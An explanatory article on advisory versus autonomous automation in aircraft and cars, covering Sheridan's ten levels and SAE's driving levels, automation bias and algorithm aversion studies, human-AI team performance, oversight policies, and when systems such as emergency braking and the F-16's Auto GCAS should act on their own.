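# Algorithms that advise and algorithms that act: how automation turns operators into supervisors, in aircraft and in cars

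## Advising, acting and supervising: the basic distinctions

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. In aircraft, cars and power stations, much of that work is noticing things and making choices, and an algorithm can contribute in two ways. An advisory algorithm informs, warns or recommends, and its output has no effect until a person acts on it. A navigation system that proposes a left turn is advisory, because the car goes left only if the driver turns the wheel. An autonomous algorithm carries out its choice without waiting for approval. An autopilot holding an altitude is autonomous in this sense because it moves the controls without the pilot's approval, even though the pilot can switch it off at any moment.

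The word "autonomous" is also used more broadly, which causes problems. In *Enough Fluff*, a US Federal Aviation Administration paper, Kaliardos (2022) complains that the term is "fraught with relative and subjective attributes". The narrow definition does not require intelligence, so even a thermostat meets it.

The person's role changes with the algorithm's. An operator controls a process directly, moment by moment, while a supervisor sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed. A driver using the accelerator is operating the car's speed, but becomes a supervisor of that speed after switching on cruise control. Pilots have worked with this change the longest and train for it, but drivers mostly do not. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) warns that drivers may have an imperfect knowledge of their cars' automation, so designs suited to cockpits may not suit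 cars.

### Ten levels, and where advice ends

Early thinking about automation tended to give each job wholly to a person or a machine. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what people do better (improvising, exercising judgement) and what machines do better (fast, repetitive, precise work), and designers could assign tasks accordingly. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied remotely controlled vehicles and mechanical arms for seabed work, which was harder to divide this way. Diving was dangerous, remote arms were clumsy, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do the work alone. They needed a way to describe the options between hand control and full automation, so in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* they proposed a scale of ten levels. The table follows Sheridan's simplified wording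 from 1992, as Inagaki reproduces it. The last column is added here to make the main boundary easier to see.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
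| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | The computer acts |

Level 4 is the highest level at which automation gives advice in the ordinary sense. Inagaki places TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, at this level. It tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but TCAS cannot move the aircraft itself, and pilots may disregard the instruction if they are certain it is wrong.

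Level 5 is a borderline case because the machine does the work but the person still makes the decision, so an algorithm at this level is not autonomous under the definition above. At level 6, silence counts as consent, so a supervisor who is busy, confused or asleep allows an action that the same silence would have blocked at level 5. For Inagaki, the person stops being the final authority at level 6, and many cockpit designers have wanted to keep that authority with the person. The American naval defence system Aegis lets a crew choose either arrangement. In one mode, everything about launching a weapon is automatic except the fire button, which a person must press. In another, the ship's defences act without the crew, because an attack may leave too little time for anyone to respond.

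Other scales have the same boundary. A report by MITRE, an American research organisation, describes a five-step scale from 1995 by the researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, in which the system goes from suggesting, to acting with the person's agreement, to acting unless the person vetoes it. Small steps across this boundary can matter. Inagaki recounts a computer simulation of an emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear power station, in which level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time and level 7 the best result on mental workload. Because the operators were simulated, the result is only a reason to look closely at the choice of level.

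The levels above 7 differ mainly in how much the person is told about the computer's actions, since its power to act hardly grows until the top level. The ten-level scale therefore measures first how far the computer narrows the choice, then who must consent, and finally how much the person is told.

### Four stages of a task

The scale also does not specify which part of a task the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each one to a different degree, from not at all to fully.

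Aircraft have systems for all four functions. Radar acquires information. A ground-proximity display analyses information by comparing the aircraft's position and height with a terrain database, and colours the dangerous ground red. TCAS chooses an action, and an autopilot carries one out. TCAS is heavily automated in the first three functions and manual in the fourth, a difference that a single automation rating would not show.

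Even the first stage can involve real power over the person. If an engine catches fire during take-off, Inagaki notes, the aircraft may delay the fire bell until it has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the pilots must commit to flying. The designers had good reason, since a bell at that moment could startle the crew into a worse decision, but the pilots did not choose to go without the information. An algorithm that only advises on actions can still determine what its user knows when deciding.

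Researchers combine the two schemes under the term "degree of automation", which covers both how late a stage the machine reaches and how much authority it has there. Using similar reasoning about air traffic control, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded, in Sheridan's account, that machines could and should do most of the work of acquiring and analysing information, while human controllers should keep the decisions, apart from certain decision aids then in development.

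### One example: a car closing on a slower car

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) is 60 metres behind another travelling at 20. The gap shrinks by 10 metres every second, so the cars will collide in six seconds unless one of them changes speed or direction.

A dashboard display that shows the gap to the car ahead as "60 m" automates the gathering of information, but the driver must still notice the number falling and work out what it means. A better display also automates analysis by dividing the gap by the closing speed and turning amber at "6 s". Neither display chooses an action, so that function remains at level 1 on the ten-level scale. Levels 2 and 3 would offer a menu of actions, such as braking or changing lanes, but a driver would not want to read a menu when a collision was seconds away. A message to brake is level 4. A bare buzzer is harder to place, since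 it signals danger without recommending a response. Level 5 would apply the brakes once the driver pressed a button to agree, which would be pointless here because pressing the brake pedal takes no longer. At level 6 the car warns the driver and then brakes unless the driver takes over in time, and at level 7 it brakes and reports afterwards.

Real systems combine several of these. The United Nations regulation on emergency braking in cars, published by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a system to detect a likely forward collision, warn the driver and then activate the brakes. A proposed amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026), would require the warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, or at the start of braking if the danger appears too suddenly for that. It also specifies a braking demand of at least 5 metres per second squared.

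With those two figures, the driver may have little time to veto the braking. Braking at exactly 5 metres per second squared, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, the car needs two seconds and 10 metres of gap to lose its extra 10 metres per second. The system must therefore start braking when the gap is 10 metres, and a warning 0.8 seconds earlier comes at 18 metres. Few drivers could hear the warning, understand it and move a foot to the pedal in that time. For most people, a system built to the minimum would therefore work like level 7, even though it is formally level 6.

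The American road safety regulator NHTSA likewise set separate requirements for warning and braking in its final rule on emergency braking in light vehicles. The same car can thus have an advisory algorithm that warns the driver of a hazard and an autonomous one that brakes for it less than a second later.

### The supervisor's work

Emergency braking lasts only moments and requires nothing from the driver beforehand, whereas adaptive cruise control can run for hours, holding a set speed and slowing down to keep a set distance from the car ahead. Adaptive cruise control is an example of supervisory control, in which a person directs a computer and the computer closes the loop with the process. Closing the loop means that the computer repeatedly measures the result, compares it with the goal and corrects the difference.

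Sheridan divided the supervisor's role into five tasks. The first is planning, which for a driver means judging whether the road and weather suit the system and choosing a speed and following distance. The supervisor then instructs the machine, which in a car takes a few button presses. The remaining tasks are to monitor what the machine does, intervene when it finishes or goes wrong, and learn from the experience. Steering and using the pedals are included only as one form of intervention.

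Instructing took much more effort in the undersea research. With one manipulator at MIT, an operator could build a routine for unscrewing a nut. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled gently. If the arm met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, and the routine repeated until the nut came free. Most of the skill now lay in preparing the routine rather than in moving the arm by hand. The operator could save the routine and run it on other nuts by pressing a button, and could take control at once by pulling on the control stick.

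Monitoring an automated system may not be easy, as an example from Inagaki shows. A car with adaptive cruise control is following car A when car C cuts in between them. The driver sees C, assumes that the system has detected it too, and does not brake. But the sensors have not detected C, and the car continues to regulate its distance from A. This can happen when nothing has broken and the driver and the system are both doing their jobs. To supervise the system well, the driver has to watch the road and also keep track of which car the system is following, a task that manual driving does not involve. Inagaki lists other mismatches, such as when the system has lost its target on a sharp bend but the driver believes it is still following one.

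Sheridan distinguished sharing control, where a person and a computer work on one function at the same time, from trading it, where each takes the whole function in turn. A driver shares control with a lane-keeping system that adds a little force to the driver's own steering. Pilots trade control with the autopilot when they fly the take-off by hand and let it fly the cruise. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents the choice between them as a debate about the pitfalls of automation, and it remains open for cars.

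### Six levels of driving automation

The car industry has its own scale. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a standards body for engineers, and better known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels. For the person in the driver's seat, what matters is mainly who watches the road and who is the fallback, meaning who must respond when the system fails or reaches its limits.

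| SAE level | What the car does | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives within set limits | Car | Driver, when asked |
| 4, high automation | Drives within set limits | Car | Car |
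| 5, full automation | Drives wherever a person could | Car | Car |

At Level 2 the driver must watch throughout, even when the car is doing all the steering, accelerating and braking. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, a signal to resume control. At Level 4 the car does not depend on a driver to take over. If nobody does, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in a safe place. Cars at Levels 2 and 3 may behave identically on the road, because the difference between these levels is in what the driver must do.

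Sheridan's scale and SAE's J3016 can rate the same system differently, so a level number means little unless one knows which scale it comes from. Emergency braking acts without the driver's consent, which puts it at 6 or 7 on Sheridan's scale. Choi explains in *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* that J3016 places it at Level 0, together with blind-spot warnings. SAE grades systems by how much of the continuing task of driving they take over, and a two-second intervention takes over none of it. A Level 0 car may therefore brake when its driver has not.

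The SAE scheme is also hard to explain to the public. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, a proposal from MIT's AgeLab, tested how well consumers interpreted the SAE terms and plainer alternatives, and settled on a single distinction between "driving" and "riding". This distinction is useful for buyers but works least well for Level 3, where a person rides until the car signals them to take over. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), the standard began as a set of technical terms and only later came to recognise human roles.

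### Objections to a single ladder

Several researchers think that ladders of this kind misdescribe how people and machines work together. In *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2018), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich argue that designers should study interdependence instead of dividing functions between people and machines. In joint work, each needs to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and be able to redirect it. The cruise control example supports their argument. The system would have the same place on a ladder whether or not the dashboard showed which car it was following, yet the driver's safety may depend on that display.

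In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) disputes a different assumption, that more automation must mean less human control. He rates the two separately. A bicycle has high human control and low automation, while an airbag has the reverse because nobody could approve its release in time. A modern camera and a robot that lets a surgeon make finer cuts are high on both, and he urges designers to aim for that combination when a task is complex and poorly understood. The critics also disagree with each other. Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates, which he attributes to Johnson and colleagues.

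Shneiderman's examples are persuasive about whole devices but less so about a single decision. The photographer chooses the picture while the camera sets the focus, so they control different things. But when a car is about to brake and its driver would prefer to swerve, only one of them can determine what happens, so the trade-off Shneiderman wants to escape is real in that case.

Kaliardos objects to the loss of detail in SAE's six levels. He starts with three driving functions (speed, steering, and responding to objects and events), each with a normal and a fallback mode. Each of these six has a matching job of judging whether conditions are suitable. Separating decisions from actions then gives at least 24 elements that a designer could assign to a person or a machine. American regulators do not use levels when they approve an aircraft design, he writes, because levels hide details that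 the examiners need.

Jamieson and Skraaning make the harshest criticism in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, where they would consider dropping the concept of levels altogether. They mention airlines that abandoned fixed hierarchies of automation levels, and a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful and no one did. The workshop is a single anecdote, but its attendees were the sort of people the levels might have helped.

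The usual defence of the levels is that they were meant only to describe automation. In his later textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan presents the 1978 scale as an answer to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and writes that guidance for designers "was never intended in the original paper". Despite his objections, Kaliardos accepts a similar defence of the SAE levels, which are "descriptive and informative, rather than normative".

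The defence is fair for the 1978 report, but it does not cover later work. The 2000 paper, which Sheridan co-wrote, was prescriptive, since it offered its four stages and their levels as an "objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. Its supporters therefore have to show that the scheme guides designers well, which depends in part on whether the degree of automation predicts how people perform. Wickens (2017) accepts that burden in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* and argues that a revised model can meet some of the doubts about its use in design. The boundary between levels 5 and 6 needs less defending, because for any one function of a machine, a designer can ask what will happen if the person does nothing, and the answer does not depend on the other eight levels.

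## How people use advice from a machine

How useful an advisory algorithm is depends on its user as well as its accuracy. The user has to notice the advice, understand it, decide whether to believe it, and act in time. Good advice doesn't help if the user fails at any of these steps, and bad advice does harm only if the user believes it and acts on it.

A driver checking a mirror will not notice an amber light on the dashboard, so urgent warnings usually come with a sound. Understanding advice may take training, and people can act on advice they have not understood. In the Basque Country, courts and police use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), reports that judges and officers often lacked the training to interpret the tool's scores, and sometimes followed its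 recommendations without examining them.

Advice is hard to believe when another source contradicts it, as when a pilot's TCAS calls for a climb and a controller says "descend". Even a person who believes the advice may have no time to use it, like the driver who gets 0.8 seconds' warning before the brakes come on. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists too little reaction time, incomprehensible outputs and too little power to intervene among the ways human involvement fails.

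### Why most warnings of a rare danger are false

A very accurate system can still produce warnings that are hard to believe. Suppose a collision warning detects 99% of real hazards and gives a false alarm in only 1% of harmless encounters, and that 1 encounter in 1,000 is a real hazard. In 100,000 encounters there are 100 hazards, and the system warns of 99 of them. The other 99,900 encounters are harmless, but 1% of them set off the warning, which adds 999 false alarms. The driver hears 1,098 warnings, of which 99 are true. As a formula:

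P(hazard, given a warning) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

Only about 9% of the warnings are true, because harmless encounters far outnumber hazards. Even if the system detected every hazard, only 100 of 1,099 warnings would be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half of the warnings true. But with the same sensors, designers usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before a warning, which makes the system miss more real hazards.

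A driver with this system gets about ten false alarms for every true one. Each false alarm takes some attention, and ignoring it does no harm, so the driver learns to ignore the next alarm. Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying too much on automation, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that could help. False alarms often cause disuse, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

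Ignoring the warnings may still be a mistake. If 9% of them are true, checking each one is worthwhile whenever missing a hazard would be more than about 11 times as bad as making a check. A crash is far worse than 11 glances at the road, so the driver should look up every time. The same reasoning doesn't justify braking hard every time, because a needless emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision.

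By the same arithmetic, silence is very reliable. Of the 98,902 encounters in which the system gives no warning, only one is a hazard. A driver may therefore learn to ignore the warnings and to treat silence as proof of safety. Treating silence this way is close to complacency, which means checking a machine less than its actual reliability warrants.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

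Automation bias covers two errors: following a machine's wrong advice (a commission error) and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error). The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied both in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points or a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

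Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

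Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the 12 where it did not. On average, each fault in the aid reduced correct responses by about four times as much as each correct prompt increased them. This difference can be missed in an average score, and in a real cockpit one unnoticed fault may matter more than many routine responses.

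The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were, so excessive trust does not fully explain their errors. A person can evidently doubt a machine in general and still accept a particular instruction while busy with something else. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

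In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found both kinds of error among professional pilots too. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), pilots on simulated flights received a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, yet they wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

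Skitka tested the obvious remedies in a further experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error. Telling students that they must verify each instruction did not help significantly, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Explaining automation bias to them reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. This is probably because people can check a wrong instruction, but have nothing to prompt a check when the system fails to announce an event. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by Vicente and Matute, likewise found in three experiments set in a medical context that warnings about errors reduced an AI system's influence on people.

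Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so these figures do not predict how often a real product would mislead a radiologist.

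Other studies found much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the 7% is not directly comparable with the mammogram results. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. Its analysis could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not.

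In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Participants with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors.

### Rejecting advice that is right

People also sometimes trust algorithms too little, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called "algorithm aversion". They let people watch a statistical model make forecasts, then asked them to stake a payment on either the model or a human forecaster. People who had seen the model make errors were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found "algorithm appreciation" instead. People gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm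 rather than another person.

The two sets of experiments differ in ways that may explain the conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the algorithm's mistakes, while Logg and colleagues generally did not. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people were choosing between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and that professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did. A newcomer with no view of the matter is therefore likely to accept an algorithm's advice, while a confident expert who has seen it fail is likely to reject it. Mosier and Skitka's students faced a different choice, because they had to decide in the middle of another task whether an instruction was worth checking.

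Showing people more evidence can change how often they distrust correct advice and how often they trust wrong advice, though not always for the better. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared doctors' reactions to the same AI model with and without software tools whose use they could verify. Doctors distrusted correct answers 4.6% of the time with the tools and 52.9% of the time without them. They trusted wrong answers at similar rates, 23.9% with the tools and 27.4% without.

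*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a more worrying effect of citations. With help from a language model, 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice had no citation, doctors who had been wrong adopted 34% of the correct advice, and doctors who had been right adopted 8% of the wrong advice. With a citation, the figures were 77% and 65%. Citations therefore made doctors more likely to follow advice but less selective about it, as the gap between accepting good and bad advice shrank from 26 percentage points to 12.

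### Whether a person with AI beats the better of the two

If people accept some bad advice and reject some good advice, adding a person to an algorithm could make results better or worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

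That second comparison is demanding, since a manager may not know in advance whether the person or the algorithm will do better, but it is the right one for deciding whether to keep a person involved in a decision. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the algorithm. Overriding an algorithm improves the results only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce, which is hard for someone who is worse at the task than the algorithm.

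The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating content such as text or images, though the gain could have been due to chance. Responding to a warning or recommendation in a vehicle is a decision task.

The loss returned in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find and analyse the studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss was absent from the reviewed studies of 2022–23, which might have meant that it was fading as AI improved. Across the update's 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outliers removed. Results were better when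 people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this association does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a newer trial in which doctors improved with AI, whether they received its opinion before or after forming their own, but still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

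*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports one exception to the pattern. People working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, outperformed the model alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not answer, so they must have done more than copy its answers. Most experiments in this literature give people a self-contained problem and time to consider it, so they are a better guide to how a doctor uses advice at a desk than to how a pilot uses it in an emergency.

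### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

Most systems offer advice on every case. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen tested a system that offered it selectively. They asked 1,096 people to estimate the risk that defendants awaiting trial would break the terms of their release. Each person judged 50 real cases with known outcomes and, in every condition, made an estimate before seeing any advice. The selective system then compared this estimate with the algorithm's and showed the algorithm's only if past data suggested it was likely to be more accurate, which happened in 37% of cases.

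The table gives two scores, and higher is better for both. If a person puts the risk at 30% and the defendant breaks the terms, the error is 0.7. The linear score is 1 minus the error. The quadratic score is 1 minus the square of the error, which penalises large misses more heavily.

| When people saw the advice | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.578 | 0.755 |
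| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| When the algorithm was likely to be closer | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Only when the algorithm really was closer | 0.653 | 0.825 |
| (Algorithm alone) | 0.603 | 0.801 |

People given selective advice did better on both scores than people given constant advice. They also roughly matched the algorithm, which the constant-advice group failed to do. The last human condition selected advice using the known outcomes, so it shows the most that better selection could achieve. People also responded more strongly to rarer advice. On average, they moved 81% of the way towards the algorithm's figure under the selective system, but only 32% when they always saw it. Among people who received advice at random, those who happened to receive less followed it more closely. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people become used to constant advice, as drivers do to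 frequent alarms.

Despite the improvement, people using the selective system wrongly classed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms as low-risk, compared with 42% under constant advice. But they wrongly classed fewer of the defendants who kept to their terms as high-risk (23% against 38%). Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The method also needs a first judgement from the user, which a driver facing a collision has no time to give. And a user who knows how the system works could take a lack of advice as approval, which would encourage omission errors.

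### Human checks as a safeguard

Many governments rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws and policy documents on such oversight. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an algorithm may recommend a decision but a person must have some part in it. Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies also create a false sense of security. Agencies can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will review its output, and can blame that person when the algorithm fails.

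The flight-simulator experiments and the meta-analyses support the claim about human ability, but the bird task shows that people can improve on an algorithm when they know the subject well. So how well a human check works depends on the person, the task and the design, and a legal requirement for "a human" specifies none of these.

The EDPS accepts most of this diagnosis but maintains that better-designed oversight can work. It says operators need a means of intervening, the information to judge the system's output, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. Several well-known failures plainly lacked at least one of these. In Poland, job-centre advisers could formally change an algorithm's classification of unemployed people, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were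 supposed to review automated debt notices to welfare claimants, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued.

These cases show that oversight fails when the conditions are missing, but they don't show that meeting the conditions is enough. The right intentions may be the hardest condition to meet. The EDPS itself cites a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending who received recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, which a clearer screen or an override button would not have changed.

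Green does not want to leave decisions to algorithms alone. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, produce evidence that the proposed human check works, and obtain public approval. These requirements are compatible with the EDPS's conditions and add a test of the human check, which those conditions lack. For instance, an agency could mix known errors into a trial set of recommendations, then count how many errors its reviewers corrected and how many correct recommendations they wrongly changed.

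The EDPS also asks organisations to give reviewers enough time. A benefits office can do this by hiring more staff, but nobody can give extra time to a driver six seconds from a collision.

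## When a machine should act without waiting

A car that brakes by itself doesn't need its driver to hear, understand and believe a warning. But it also brakes for false alarms, including those the driver would have ignored, so automatic action can do more harm than a warning as well as more good. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offered a way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's benefit or harm multiplied by its probability. The result depends on how often the person and the machine each miss failures and raise false alarms, how common failures are, and how much good or harm right and wrong decisions do.

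### A rule for choosing between warning and acting

The same method gives a simple rule for a narrower choice. Suppose a machine can detect a danger, and its designer must decide whether it should warn the person or act by itself. Five quantities matter:

- p, the chance that an alarm is true
- r, the chance that the person responds correctly in time to a true alarm
- q, the chance that the person makes a needless manoeuvre on a false alarm
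- M, the cost of a miss, such as a crash
- F, the cost of a needless manoeuvre

With a warning, accidents happen when the danger is real and the person fails to respond, and some false alarms still lead to needless manoeuvres. The expected cost is p(1 − r)M + (1 − p)qF. Automatic action, if it always works, prevents all of those accidents but makes a needless manoeuvre on every false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Acting is therefore better when:

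p(1 − r)M > (1 − p)(1 − q)F

The left side is the harm from accidents that the person would have failed to prevent, and the right side is the harm from needless manoeuvres that the person would have avoided.

In the earlier collision-warning example, about 9% of alarms were true. Suppose that drivers brake needlessly for half of the false alarms, and that a crash is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. If drivers respond correctly to 80% of true alarms, the left side is 1.8F and the right side is 0.455F, so the car should brake. If they respond correctly to 99%, the left side falls to 0.09F and a warning is better. The table shows how the break-even point changes with the share of alarms that are true, with the other assumptions unchanged.

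| Share of alarms that are true | A warning is better only if people respond correctly to more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% of true alarms |
| 9% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 99.94% |

So an alarm that is usually wrong can still justify automatic action if a needless manoeuvre does little harm. But at 9%, ten of every eleven automatic stops would be needless, and many drivers would switch the system off. The rule accounts for that reaction only if the designer includes it in F.

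It also assumes that the machine's action always works. If it works only in a fraction s of real emergencies, s − r replaces 1 − r on the left side. In the example with an 80% response rate, acting is no longer better than warning once s falls to about 85%. If the person is more likely than the machine to handle the emergency well, a warning is always better.

Designers can make automatic action more likely to be justified by delaying it. As a collision gets closer, the evidence gets stronger and fewer alarms are false. A person who was going to respond has also had the chance to do so, so in most of the remaining cases nobody will. But a late manoeuvre must be violent and has little margin for error. A warning needs to come much earlier, so the best setting for a warning may be a poor one for automatic action. *Systems with Human Monitors* notes that designers usually choose the alarm threshold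 that gives the machine the best detection and false-alarm rates by itself, but that this does not give the best results for the machine and the person together.

### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

Airliners have long carried ground-proximity warnings, which tell the pilots to pull up but leave them to do it. In a fighter, a hard turn drains blood from the pilot's brain, and the pilot may lose consciousness while the aircraft dives. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so r is zero however good the warning is.

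The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had a working alternative by the early 1990s, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The programme then stalled over questions about how much good it would do. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, compared accident reports with hours flown. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, Mapes found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were unable to react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in 2014.

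Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its satellite position and altitude, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path meets the ground, the system prompts the pilot to steer away. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity and then hands back control. This is level 6 on Sheridan's scale, because the pilot has a short time to avoid the ground before the system acts.

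The designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked three requirements. First, it must do no harm, which rules out manoeuvres beyond the limits of the aircraft or pilot. Second, it must not interfere, because fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose. Preventing collisions comes third, because pilots would switch off a system that spoiled their attacks. The recovery therefore starts only when a crash is almost certain. Air Force Magazine reports that in the system's first save, it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing dive a split second before impact.

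Airman Magazine also describes a student who fainted in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor shouted "Two recover" over the radio. Less than four seconds before impact, Auto GCAS levelled the wings and climbed. Popular Science reports two rescues in 2020 in which the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to complete it, so a system can act automatically and still let the pilot take part.

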